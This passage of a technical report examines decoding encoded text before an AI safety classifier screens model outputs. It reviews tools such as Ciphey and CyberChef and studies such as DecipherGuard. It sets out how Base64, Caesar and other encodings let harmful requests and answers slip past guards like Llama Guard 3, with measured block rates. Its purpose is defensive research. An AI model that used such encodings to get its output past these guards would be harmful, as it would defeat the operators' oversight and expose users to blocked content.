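Trying popular schemes first is sensible for puzzles but works poorly for a filter. A timeout cuts off the rare schemes, which come last, and a user trying to get past the filter has no reason to choose a popular one. The random base score also means that two runs on the same text can try schemes in a different order, so a filter with a tight time limit might catch an answer in one run and miss it in the next.

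Ciphey processes one text at a time but runs the decoders on that text in parallel. It starts no more decoders once one finds plaintext. According to ciphey's notes on parallelization, processing several texts at once may bring little speedup if the decoders already keep every processor core busy. Operators who screen many answers at the same time could give each answer its own core.

A more important gap is that Ciphey can fail when it has to undo a Caesar shift before another encoding. The Caesar module returns 25 texts if none of them is readable, and Ciphey stores them as a single node. When the search reaches that node, it passes only the first text to the decoders. This does no harm in the worked example, because the shift is the last step to be undone. But if someone had applied Base64 and then ROT13, the search would have to undo ROT13 first, and it would never pass the correct text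 to the decoders.

In a comment in ciphey's breadth-first code, the developers describe this problem as an old bug, in which the program passed only the first shift on to Base64, and introduce a test meant to guard against it. However, the test string, MTkyLjE2OC4wLjE=, is plain Base64 for 192.168.0.1, so one step solves it and the test passes whether or not the bug is there. Elsewhere in the same code, they note that the program should probably create a separate node for each text, as the pseudocode above does.

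### How CyberChef finds nested layers

CyberChef's automatic detection operation, Magic, uses recursion, whereas Ciphey uses a ranked queue. Magic has a search pattern for each scheme with a predictable structure. It tests the data against every pattern, runs the decoder for each match, and repeats the process on each result up to a maximum depth that the user sets. It scores each branch by how much the result looks like meaningful data.

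Magic lists its results in order of likelihood and doesn't stop when it finds something readable. The developer n1474335 (2018) gives an example in *'Magic' operation* with data wrapped in three layers. The top result came from three steps (Base64, decompression, hexadecimal) and looked like English. The second came from the Base64 step alone and looked like a compressed file. The untouched data came third, and its closest language match was Portuguese.

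As the Portuguese result shows, ranking always produces a closest language, even for data that isn't language. A filter using this method would also need to ignore results below a minimum score.

Magic depends on patterns, so it avoids the useless branches that Caesar shifts create, but it probably can't finish the worked example. It would decode the Base64 to "zrrg ng abba", but letter-shifted text has no structure for a pattern to match. n1474335 listed trying rotations as a possible addition, which would be optional because it would "drastically increase the running time". The optional intensive mode that CyberChef now documents adds 255 branches for single-byte XOR (a simple kind of encryption), 7 for rotating the bits within each byte, and conversions between more than 40 character sets. The documentation doesn't mention letter shifts.

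### When to stop

A search can end because it finds plaintext, runs out of texts to try, or runs out of time. Ciphey has no depth limit. Its source code contains a maximum depth of 100, but uses it only to decide when to shrink the record of seen texts. Once that record passes about 100,000 entries, the program deletes half of them to save memory, so it may search some texts a second time. In practice, a fruitless search ends when the timer runs out, which takes 5 seconds on the command line and 10 seconds in the chat bot, according to ciphey's overview.

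If the search finds nothing, Ciphey returns the same empty result whether it tried everything or ran out of time. That is fine for solving puzzles, but a filter needs to know which happened, because only a completed search rules out readable text that its decoders could reach within the depth limit. The pseudocode therefore returns a status along with the texts.

Ciphey stops at the first plaintext it finds, but the design note *Timer Automatically stop decryptions after 60 seconds* mentions that users commonly asked for every decryption found within a time period. The case for continuing past the first plaintext is stronger for an output filter.

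The first "plaintext" a decoder finds may be wrong. One of ciphey's tests uses the ROT13 text "Ebgngr zr 13 cynprf!", which should decode to "Rotate me 13 places!". An earlier version returned "Fchohs as 13 dzoqsg!", the result of moving each letter by one place, possibly because "as" is an English word. The developers now skip this test because, according to their comment, the English checker "still isn't good". A filter that stopped there would send the classifier gibberish instead of the real text.

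The other reason is that harmless, readable text can contain another encoded layer. Suppose an answer in Base64 decodes to "Your reference number is 6D656574206174206E6F6F6E". This passes the plaintext check because it is an English sentence. If the search stops here, the classifier receives a harmless remark about a reference number, although one more decoding step would turn the number into "meet at noon". The search therefore has to keep trying to decode readable text, so the pseudocode adds every candidate to the queue, readable or not.

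Ciphey has a mode that collects all the plaintexts it finds until the timer expires, but it wouldn't catch encoded layers beneath readable text. The code stores a readable text for display and doesn't add it to the queue. It also discards whatever the other decoders in the same batch had produced from the parent text. The mode is useful for ambiguous puzzles with several possible answers.

Sending every readable candidate to the classifier adds classifier calls. The filter can limit them by stopping as soon as the classifier labels a candidate harmful, because one harmful reading is enough to block the answer. This does little for average speed, since the classifier finds nothing harmful in most answers and the filter has to search those to the end. Stopping at the first readable text wouldn't shorten those searches much either, because most harmless answers contain no hidden text.

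### Several encoded stretches in one answer

So far the search has started from a single encoded string, but a model's answer is more likely to mix ordinary text with an encoded passage or two. CyberChef's users handle such material by hand. The Fork operation, according to CyberChef's help text, splits the input into lines and runs all later operations on each line separately. The Subsection operation restricts later steps to the parts of the input that match a pattern. Pulsedive's *Tool Guide* uses it to decode only the Base64 strings longer than 15 characters.

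A filter has to find the encoded stretches itself, as gitleaks does, and then choose what each node in its search represents. If a node is the whole answer and each step decodes one stretch, the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of stretches. Ten stretches with one layer each give 1,024 nodes, because each stretch can be either decoded or not. Searching each stretch separately reaches the same plaintexts with only ten decodings.

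The classifier should see the decoded passages together, in their original places, because passages that are harmless separately may be harmful together. If a passage has several readable versions, the filter can list them one after another in that place instead of building a separate copy of the answer for every combination.

Searching each decoded piece separately can miss an inner encoding that spans several outer ones. For instance, if a model splits a long Base64 string over several lines and encodes each line in hexadecimal, each line decodes to only a fragment of the Base64. Some fragments may be misaligned or too short to pass the plaintext check. The filter should therefore reassemble the answer after each round of decoding and scan it again from the beginning.

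ROT13 is harder to unwrap because it uses ordinary letters, so the characters don't show where a shifted passage begins. The filter can shift the whole answer, but that scrambles the parts that were already readable. "The answer is: zrrg ng abba" becomes "Gur nafjre vf: meet at noon", and only half the words are English. A long plain introduction would lower that share further, and the whole text could then fail the plaintext check at every shift. Checking each sentence separately avoids this, although short sentences contain less text to check.

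## What does each extra layer of decoding cost?

A search that tries every decoder on every result can grow very quickly with depth. Call a sequence of decoding steps, such as Base64 and then ROT13, a chain. With k decoders there are k chains of one step, k² chains of two steps and k^d chains of d steps, so a search to depth d has at most this many chains:

k + k² + … + k^d = k(k^d − 1) / (k − 1)

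Five decoders give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possible chains of up to three layers, and 3,905 of up to five. Sixteen decoders give 4,368 chains of up to three layers, and more than a million of up to five.

The number of texts that the decoders can produce from one input is k, so a module that tries all 25 Caesar shifts adds 25 to k. Decoders for Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding and Morse, plus the 25 shifts, make k = 29, which gives 25,259 chains of up to three decodings.

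### How far pruning cuts the number

Few of these chains get past their first step, because most decoders reject most texts. The earlier example, enJyZyBuZyBhYmJh, is "meet at noon" encoded in ROT13 and then Base64. Consider a filter with five decoders (Base64, hexadecimal, URL, Morse and ROT13) that ignores Base64 or hexadecimal stretches shorter than eight characters and discards unprintable results. Searching to depth three, it would produce three new texts instead of 155: "zrrg ng abba", the ROT13 version of the original string, and "meet at noon". Every other chain fails to decode or repeats a text the filter already has.

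An answer with nothing encoded in it takes even less compute to check. The four decoders that look for a format find nothing, so the search ends after one round whatever the depth limit is. Gitleaks also stops when there are no new encoded segments, so a very high depth setting doesn't cause that many passes, according to its documentation. The documentation claims that decoding "only minimally increases scan times", but gives no measurements.

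This kind of pruning does little for Caesar shifts, because they apply to any text with letters in it. If the filter in the example tries all 25 shifts instead of ROT13 alone, the search produces 51 new texts, one from Base64 and 50 from shifting two strings.

That is still far below 25,259, because two shifts in a row only repeat an earlier text. The shifts therefore add 25 texts for each new text that another decoder uncovers, rather than multiplying the total by 25 at every level. Chains that alternate between shifts and Base64 still take a lot of computation, because the program has to decode every shifted string to find the right one. ciphey's developers write that the original program was too slow for a path such as ROT13, Base64, ROT13. The rewrite is fast enough, but they plan to turn the feature off eventually.

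A developer may have to give up a lot of coverage to limit Caesar decoding, as the secret scanner KeyHog (the keyhog-scanner package) does. Its Caesar decoder ignores strings under 16 characters, never runs on its own output, and skips source code and plain text files. It keeps a shifted result only if the result contains a digit, a run of eight letters or digits, and a prefix that some provider uses for its access keys. An output filter can't copy those last three tests, because harmful prose has no fixed prefix. It could decode only ROT13, the best-known shift, but it would miss the other 24.

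### Computing time

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement in *DecipherGuard*, though they tested prompts rather than outputs. Their system puts decoders in front of a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They timed it on about 22,700 prompts, running the decoders on a desktop processor and the guard model on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

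| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 333 ms |
| Base64 decoding | 0.2 ms |
| Detecting and translating Zulu | 0.5 ms |
| Trying the Caesar shifts | 37 ms |
| Whole system | 370.7 ms |

The decoders add 11% to the total, nearly all of it from the letter shifts. Shifting takes almost no time, but the system runs a language detector on every shifted version. If a text goes through all the shifts, 37 ms works out to about 1.5 ms per shift.

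These figures may not apply directly to outputs. The published algorithm checks the unshifted text first and stops at the first version that the detector labels English. Plain English should therefore need only one check, which suggests that the 37 ms describes texts that went through many shifts. An output filter can't stop so early. Answers also tend to be longer than prompts, and checking them sentence by sentence takes more detector calls.

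The system undoes only one layer, so the times for deeper nesting are rough extrapolations. Three layers of Base64 would take 0.6 ms, which is negligible compared with the guard's running time. Each new text that needs a full set of shifts would add 37 ms, so the example above, with two such texts, would take about 74 ms.

The scanner KeyHog allows 50 ms to decode each chunk of a file, which its developers describe as about ten times what a normal chunk needs. That implies around 5 ms for a full search of a normal chunk with 14 kinds of decoder. However, KeyHog skips the shifts for many files and checks for key formats, whereas a filter would check for language.

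### Classifier calls

Running the guard on every candidate would take far more compute than decoding. At 333 ms per call, 155 candidates take 52 seconds and 3,905 take about 22 minutes. Running the calls in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

Yang and colleagues avoid extra calls by replacing the prompt with its decoded version, so the guard always runs once. This is risky because if the decoding is wrong, the guard never receives the original. A filter that puts decoded passages back into a copy of the answer can work with just one additional call, or one longer call containing both versions. Either way, the extra guard computation depends on how many candidates pass the plaintext check, not on how many chains the search tried. It is usually zero for an answer without encoded text.

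### False alarms

Each additional candidate text gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless candidates, its mistakes are independent, and one flag blocks an answer. A harmless answer with n candidates then has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing without a flag, so the filter blocks a share 1 − 0.999ⁿ of such answers.

| Decoders | Depth | Candidates | Harmless answers blocked |
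|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 155 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,905 | 98.0% |
| 16 | 3 | 4,368 | 98.7% |

No operator could accept a filter that blocks one harmless answer in seven. But that figure is too high because it assumes that the guard's mistakes on different candidates are independent. The candidates all come from the same answer, and many share most of their text. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless paragraph about drug doses, it will probably flag the same paragraph in several candidates, but the first mistake is already enough to block the answer. If the guard always gave every candidate the same result, the share of harmless answers blocked would stay at 0.1%. The true figure lies between the two.

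The plaintext check makes a bigger difference. If it rejects 99% of wrong candidates, an average of 1.55 out of 155 reach the classifier, and even if the classifier's mistakes are independent, they add only about 0.16 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. This is another reason to keep the check strict for Caesar shifts. The classifier's 0.1% false-alarm rate is also only an illustration, because its error rate on ordinary answers may not hold for half-readable text, which is rare in its training data.

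KeyHog's developers ran into the same problem with pattern matching. Their Caesar decoder turned ordinary code comments into strings that matched the format of an access key. It also turned one company's real key into what looked like another company's, because a shift of 23 happened to produce the second company's prefix. They added the tests described above to stop this.

### How deeply can a model nest its answer?

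A decoder only has to go as deep as a model can write. One limit is length, since each layer of Base64 makes the text a third longer and each layer of hexadecimal doubles it. A message of 1,000 characters grows as follows:

| Layers | Base64 only | Hexadecimal only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,336 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,784 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,380 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 3,176 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 4,236 | 32,000 |

This limit is weak because a model that can write 32,000 characters in one answer can fit the message inside five layers of hexadecimal or about twelve of Base64. ROT13 adds no length, so a chain that alternates between ROT13 and Base64 grows only at every other layer.

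Accuracy is probably a tighter limit, because a model that writes an encoding itself has to get long strings of meaningless characters right. Suppose it writes each character correctly 99.9% of the time. One layer of Base64 around the 1,000-character message then has no errors about 26% of the time, and three layers about 9%. A message can survive a few errors, but nesting spreads them. One wrong character in the outer Base64 can corrupt two characters of the inner string, and these can corrupt three characters of the plaintext. A missing character does more damage. Errors that make the answer unreadable to a screener also reduce the harm, because the user can't read it either.

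No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how reliably models write nested encodings. Rahman and Kim's test of writing covered only one layer at a time. There is broader evidence on how well models read encoded text, but it can't show how well they write it. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models tasks with the material to be read encoded in one layer of Base64 or a Caesar cipher. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 83.0 to 44.6 with Base64 and to 63.1 with Caesar. GPT-4o's score on maths problems in several languages fell from 53.1 to 5.2 with Base64. GPT-4 was no worse at judging whether film reviews were positive when they were in Base64 than when they were in plain text.

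Both models date from the first half of 2024, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what current models can do. A model that can run code can use an ordinary library to add any number of layers of encoding without error. It then only has to copy the result, unless the user receives the program's output directly.

Without a measurement, an operator has to choose the decoding depth by judgement or test the model. In a simple test, the operator asks the model for harmless sentences encoded in one, two, three and more layers, decodes the answers with ordinary software and records how many are readable.

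### Depth limits in other security software

Developers of other security tools have also had to choose a maximum decoding depth, and most chose a small one. Gitleaks sets it to zero by default, which turns decoding off. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes a scanner option, also off by default, for secrets "one encoding layer deep". Rice's *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* describes a successor to Gitleaks that handles doubly and triply encoded secrets by default.

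An earlier version of the scanner, KeyHog's *decode.rs*, limits decoding to two levels because that covers the common case of hexadecimal inside Base64 or the reverse, triple encoding is "vanishingly rare in codebases", and each level multiplies the number of candidates. The developers add that an attacker who encodes three times would also get past every other current scanner, but that doesn't make the third layer any safer to ignore.

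At a depth limit of two, KeyHog can undo four layers of URL encoding, because its URL decoder looks for remaining escapes after its first pass and, if it finds any, decodes again within the same step. Comparing depth limits between tools therefore requires checking what each one counts as a step.

Secret scanners mostly look for mistakes, such as a password that a developer encoded for a configuration file and then published. An output filter must handle people who nest encodings on purpose, so malware scanners are a closer comparison. pydepgate's *Decode Payloads* describes a scanner for Python packages that decodes one to eight layers when the user turns decoding on. It calls four layers sufficient for most real attacks and cites one, through version 1.82.8 of the LiteLLM package, whose chain ended at the third layer. Because a program can build such a chain without error, the example is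 evidence of how deeply attackers choose to nest encodings but doesn't show how many layers a language model could manage.

Antivirus programs and web firewalls also have to handle nested layers. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, opens archives inside archives to 17 levels by default. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a common collection of web firewall rules, includes a stricter, optional rule that flags a request as suspicious if it still contains URL escapes after the firewall has decoded it once. The firewall therefore doesn't need to decode the second layer.

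A depth limit alone doesn't bound the work, so most of these tools also limit something else. For each chunk, KeyHog stops after 50 ms, 1,000 decoded texts or 64 MiB of decoded data. *pleno dlp@v0.7.0*, the documentation for a small data-leak scanner, lists a depth of four for archives, 50 MiB for each file inside them and 200 MiB in total. The size limits matter for compressed data, since a tiny archive can expand into gigabytes. Base64 and hexadecimal only shrink when decoded, so a filter that doesn't handle compressed data can omit size limits. It still needs a limit on time or on the number of candidates, because an answer can contain thousands of short strings that each need testing.

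### What to do when the budget runs out

If a filter reaches a limit before it finishes checking an answer, it can pass the answer, block it or escalate it to a slower check, and the operator must decide in advance which it will do.

KeyHog passes content that it runs out of time to decode. It returns what it has found so far and writes a message that appears only in debugging logs. The developers used to show a warning when a file reached the size or number limit, but they made it less prominent because files full of nested encodings triggered it on every scan, which made the scanner look broken. Stopping quietly is reasonable for a tool that searches a developer's own files, but in an output filter it lets anyone who can make an answer slow to decode keep it from being fully decoded. ClamAV also passes files that exceed a limit by default, but an administrator can have it raise an alert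 on them.

Blocking closes that gap but creates false alarms. The KeyHog example suggests they could be common wherever users work with logs, configuration files or other data with many encoded parts. A user who asked for help with such a file would get no answer because the filter was slow, even though it had found no evidence of harm.

Escalation delays a few answers. If 1% of answers exhaust the first budget and each gets five more seconds of decoding, the average delay rises by only 50 ms per answer. The affected users do have to wait, and the second check may also run out of time, so the operator still needs a rule for that case.

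How a filter handles an unfinished search should depend on which limit stopped it. If the filter has removed three layers and the result is still a long string that decodes to printable text, someone has almost certainly nested the encoding deliberately, because long random strings rarely decode to printable text. Few harmless answers will look like this, so blocking or escalating them will cause few false alarms. Pydepgate goes further and reports nested encoding as a finding in itself. Running out of time on a long answer with many short strings is much weaker evidence of deliberate nesting, so a second, slower pass makes more sense than a block. The search should therefore report which limit stopped it and what was left to decode.

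## How much more does a filter catch when text is decoded first?

If a guard blocks a share b of harmful texts in plain language and a share e in encoded form, and a decoder recovers a share r of the encoded texts, then decoding adds about r × (b − e) to the share of encoded texts blocked. This assumes the guard treats decoded text like any other plain text. The gain can't exceed b − e, so testing the guard on plain and encoded texts, without a decoder, shows the largest possible gain.

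### Guards without a decoder

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless prompts on the same topics. They transformed each prompt in 19 ways. Twelve were encodings and ciphers, two reordered letters or words, and five changed how characters look or added invisible ones. A short plain sentence before each transformed prompt named the scheme. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful prompts each guard blocked under most of the transformations.

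| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 98 | 99 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Base64, hexadecimal, Morse and eight other encodings and ciphers | 0 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |

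The first row adds two figures from the study, the block rate on harmless prompts and the difference in block rate between harmful and harmless prompts. A count of zero in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

For Base64, b is close to 1 and e is close to 0, so the gain from decoding almost equals r, the share of texts that the decoder recovers. That share would be low for Vigenère, one of the twelve ciphers, because a decoder couldn't guess its longer key the way it guesses a Caesar shift. The gain is much smaller for look-alike letters, at most 6 points for Llama Guard 3, because the guard already handles most of them. The gain can also differ widely between guards. Converting full-width letters to ordinary ones could add 13 points for Llama Guard 3 and 99 for WildGuard.

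The high value of b comes with false alarms. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 23 of the 100 harmless prompts when they were written in plain language, and WildGuard blocked 45, because these prompts touch on the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. Decoding a harmless text on such a subject exposes it to the same false alarms.

### Unread or unenforced

A guard can pass an encoded request because it never internally recovers the harmful content (a capability failure) or because it recovers the content and still returns "safe" (a policy failure).

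The verdict alone can't distinguish the two failures, so Zhang and colleagues also examined the guards' activations, the numbers a model passes from layer to layer. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful from harmless plain-language prompts by their activations, then applied it to the activations for encoded prompts without refitting it. If the probe still separates harmful from harmless prompts, information about the harm must have survived the encoding. Comparing the probe's result with the guard's verdict shows which failure occurred.

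However, a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, and most of the work went into ruling these out. The table shows the number of transformations, out of 19, for which the probe's result still counted after each further check.

| Checks applied so far | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with transformations that the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
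| Test on prompts that the probe hasn't seen | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison with plain prompts in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

The length check matters because the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Encoding preserves that difference, so a probe that only measures length would seem to detect harm in Base64. The ordinary test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the probe does better on the real ones. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, more than half of the Llama Guard results no longer passed.

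For the next check, they asked the general-purpose models on which the two guards were built to write out the encoded prompts in plain language. Llama 3.1, the base of Llama Guard 3, failed every time on 12 of the 19 transformations, and Mistral 7B, the base of WildGuard, failed every time on 14. The probe's score on those texts must come from something other than decoded content, so a result has to beat that score by a clear margin. This removed the most striking finding of their first analysis, an apparent policy failure under one of the Caesar shifts. The probe had marked 77 of 100 harmful prompts as recognised while Llama Guard 3 blocked none of them, but the base model couldn't decode that shift at all.

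The encoded prompts were also encoded versions of the plain prompts used to fit the probe, so the probe could have recognised particular prompts instead of their harmfulness. Fitting the probe on half the prompts and testing it on the other half lowered its best score from 0.985 to 0.845, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under one transformation, WildGuard blocked 25 of the harmful prompts, but it also blocked 44 harmless plain prompts that carried the same introductory sentence, so its verdicts there are weak evidence about the content.

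Only the invisible-character transformation gave clear evidence of policy failure in both guards. Llama Guard 3 passed about 8 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard about 7, even though the probe found the harmful content in their activations. These numbers are small, and both guards block this transformation most of the time.

For the ciphers, Zhang and colleagues report the cause as "unmeasured". The probe found no reliable trace of the content, but that does not prove the guards never recovered it. A linear probe at one position in one layer can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or somewhere else.

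A decoder fixes a capability failure because the guard no longer has to recover the plain text. It fixes a policy failure only if the guard blocks the same content in plain language, since the unfamiliar form was then the problem. If the guard passes the plain version too, only a better guard will help.

The first case was by far the more common in this test. Llama Guard 3 let through 17 harmful prompts with invisible characters but only 2 in plain language, so it would have blocked at least 15 of the 17 if a program had first deleted the extra characters. WildGuard would have blocked at least 28 of the 29 it let through.

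### DecipherGuard's decoders

The largest test with a decoder is Yang and colleagues' evaluation of DecipherGuard, which also screened prompts. They applied ten attacks to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts from four public collections, which gave 18,790 attack prompts. Only three attacks hide the words of the request: Base64, a Caesar cipher, and translation into Zulu, a language that few guards handle well. Five put the request inside a misleading template, such as a role-play, and two hide it in program code. The test also included 2,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

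DecipherGuard's decoders run in a fixed order and stop after the first success:

1. The program tries to decode the whole prompt as Base64. If this works, the result goes to the guard.
2. Otherwise, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu. If so, Google's translation service turns it into English.
3. Otherwise, the program tries the Caesar shifts and runs the language detector on each version until it finds English.

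This order makes sense because the most distinctive format comes first and the shifts, which can be applied to any text, come last. But the program has weaknesses that an output filter should avoid. It decodes only whole prompts, so it would probably miss a Base64 passage in the middle of a sentence. Only English text ends the search through the shifts, so the program tries all of them on a harmless question in French. If no version counts as English, the published pseudocode doesn't pass any text to the guard, though the actual program presumably does.

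Another oddity in the pseudocode is that it shifts the text by 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but applies each shift to the already shifted text. The total shifts are then 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and a program that followed this literally would reach only 14 of the 26 positions. This is probably a slip, since the written description mentions all 25 shifts. Anyone building a decoder from the pseudocode would need to start each shift from the original text.

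### DecipherGuard's catch rates

DecipherGuard combines these decoders with a version of Llama Guard 3 that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the attacks. The table compares the complete system with the original Llama Guard 3.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 alone | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
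| All ten attacks | 57.48% | 94.05% |

Decoding can't account for all of the Base64 result. Without any attack, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of the same unsafe prompts, so a perfect decoder in front of the original guard should bring the Base64 block rate to about 82%. The other 17 points must come from the fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested the guard with each of the two components alone. For each version, they report the block rate and a score equal to the square root of the product of the block rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. The approximate false-alarm rates in the last column are calculated from the block rate and the score.

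| Version | Attack prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoders | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone raised the average block rate across ten attacks by 18.58 percentage points. The gain looks small beside the Base64 figure because the decoders have nothing to undo in seven of the attacks. If the whole gain came from the other three, their average block rate rose by about 62 points, from 13% to 75%.

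With perfect decoding and translation, all three attacks would reach the plain-language rate of 81.64%, an average gain of 68 points. The decoders achieved roughly 90% of that gain, so in the terms used above, r was about 0.9 on average, with b at 0.82 and e at 0.13. These estimates assume that the decoders left the other seven attacks unchanged. They also include Zulu, where the result depends on a translation service, so r for Base64 alone was probably higher.

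The decoders had no visible effect on false alarms either. This is unsurprising, because all the harmless prompts were in plain language and contained almost nothing for the Base64 decoder to decode.

### Did fine-tuning teach the guard to flag the format?

After fine-tuning, the decoders added only 1.74 points. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 91.67% and 92.09%, a difference of 0.42 points. At face value, these results suggest that a fine-tuned guard hardly needs a decoder.

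Without the decoders, the fine-tuned guard missed 7.69% of the attack prompts. The ten attacks are equally common in the test, so even if every miss was a Base64, Caesar or Zulu prompt, the guard must have blocked at least 74% of the prompts using those three. The original guard blocked 13%. So the fine-tuned guard learned to block prompts that were still encoded.

The guard learned this from only 940 attack prompts, about 94 for each attack. The correct answer was always "unsafe", because the training set had no harmless prompts, encoded or plain. From such examples, a guard might learn to decode Base64 strings, or it might just learn to label them all unsafe.

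The second explanation is more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the base model of Llama Guard 3 couldn't decode 12 of 19 transformations, including at least one Caesar shift, and 94 examples with a one-word answer seem too few to teach it to decode. They also found little sign that the two off-the-shelf guards react to the mere appearance of an encoding, which suggests that a guard that does so learned it in later training. This isn't proof, because Llama 3.1 might already read some Base64, and the fine-tuning might have taught the guard to act on what it read.

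One could test which explanation is right by encoding the 2,000 harmless prompts in Base64 and counting how many the guard blocks. A guard that classifies prompts by their decoded content would pass nearly all of them, while one that reacts to the format would block most. Yang and colleagues used the harmless prompts only in plain language, so the false-alarm rate of about 1% fits either explanation.

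If the fine-tuned guard blocks everything in Base64, decoding can add very little to the catch rate. It could still prevent many false alarms, because a harmless Base64 prompt would reach the guard as an ordinary question. The ablation can't show this possible advantage over fine-tuning, because it measures false alarms only on harmless prompts in plain language.

The distinction is more pressing for outputs, because a guard that had learned to treat Base64 as unsafe would block every harmless Base64 answer.

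### Other tests on ciphered text

Decoding also helps a much smaller guard. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses them to estimate the probability of harm. It caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. Decoding raised the average estimated probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.63, where the threshold for blocking was 0.25. The classifier wasn't trained on encoded prompts, so the gain comes from the decoding step, which also adds the word "DECODED" in front of the decoded text.

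That marker makes the result harder to interpret because it could raise the score of any decoded text, harmful or not, and Ahmed and colleagues tested no harmless prompts in Base64. The search for Base64 might also cause false alarms. As they describe it, the search matches any four characters in a row from the Base64 alphabet, and almost every English sentence contains such a run. The reported false-alarm figures conflict, so they don't show whether it does. The best classifier has a precision of 95.2%, so about 5% of the prompts it blocked were harmless. Yet in the threshold analysis, the highest score among the 2,000 harmless test prompts is 0.027, far too low for the guard to block any of them.

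Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They gave GPT-4o texts in several ciphers and asked it to decrypt them. In one arm, Llama Guard screened the encrypted text before GPT-4o received it. In another, Llama Guard screened GPT-4o's decrypted answer. The table shows how often the user received an exact copy of the original text.

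| Text | No guard | Guard reads encrypted text | Guard reads decrypted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, Caesar | 76% | 73% | 7% |
| Harmful instructions, Morse | 86% | 87% | 13% |
| Openings of harmful answers, Caesar | 95% | 93% | 23% |
| Openings of harmful answers, Morse | 89% | 91% | 22% |
| Harmless texts, Caesar | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless texts, Morse | 86% | 85% | 87% |

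Here GPT-4o decrypted the text. The guard made almost no difference when it read the encrypted text, but it stopped most of the harmful texts once they were decrypted, without blocking noticeably more harmless ones. The guard was the same in both conditions and had no fine-tuning, so the difference must come mostly from the form of the text. The test had only 78 harmless texts per cipher, but they were enciphered, unlike the harmless prompts in the DecipherGuard and Reflex-Guard tests.

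The openings of harmful answers got through more often than the instructions, perhaps because short phrases like "Sure, here is how" contain less for a guard to detect than a full answer would. Maskey and colleagues also count it as a fault that the guard blocks the decryption of harmful instructions, because decrypting a request isn't the same as fulfilling it. Operators who add a decoder need a policy on this, since the guard will then screen harmful-sounding text that the user may only have wanted to translate.

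### When decoding makes things worse

Decoding can also lower the catch rate if the decoded text replaces the original. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested five guards that screen prompts for models that accept both text and images. Of the eleven attacks they used, one was Base64, four disguised the text in other ways, and six put it in a picture. Their decoder is a language model that copies out any text in a picture and then restates the request in a sentence or two. It is more flexible than a program that reverses Base64, but less faithful. On the pictures, the copied text kept about 80% of the important words of the original request, and the restatement kept about 40%.

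A harmful request counted as successful if at least one of the eleven attacks worked, since a determined user would try more than one. The table shows results for two of the guards with one target model, Qwen2.5-VL.

| Guard | What it reads | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original prompt | 77% | 48% |
| WildGuard | Decoded prompt | 68% | 62% |
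| WildGuard | Both | 43% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original prompt | 66% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded prompt | 78% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Both | 49% | 36% |

With Llama Guard 3, more harmful requests succeeded after decoding than before. The main cause was an attack that wraps the request in program code. The guard blocked 94% of these prompts in their original form but only 21% after the decoder restated them in prose, because the restatement removed whatever the guard had been reacting to. Giving the guard both versions prevented most of the extra successes. DecipherGuard also replaces the prompt with its decoded version, so it has the same weakness in principle, although a Base64 decoder that works correctly loses no information.

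The rates in the last column don't apply to ordinary use, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous and aren't. The target model refused 26% of them with no guard at all. The rows can still be compared with each other. Screening both versions raised refusals with every guard tested, by much more for WildGuard than for Llama Guard 3. An operator choosing a guard to put behind a decoder should therefore test how it handles sensitive but harmless text, since decoding will expose it to more of that text.

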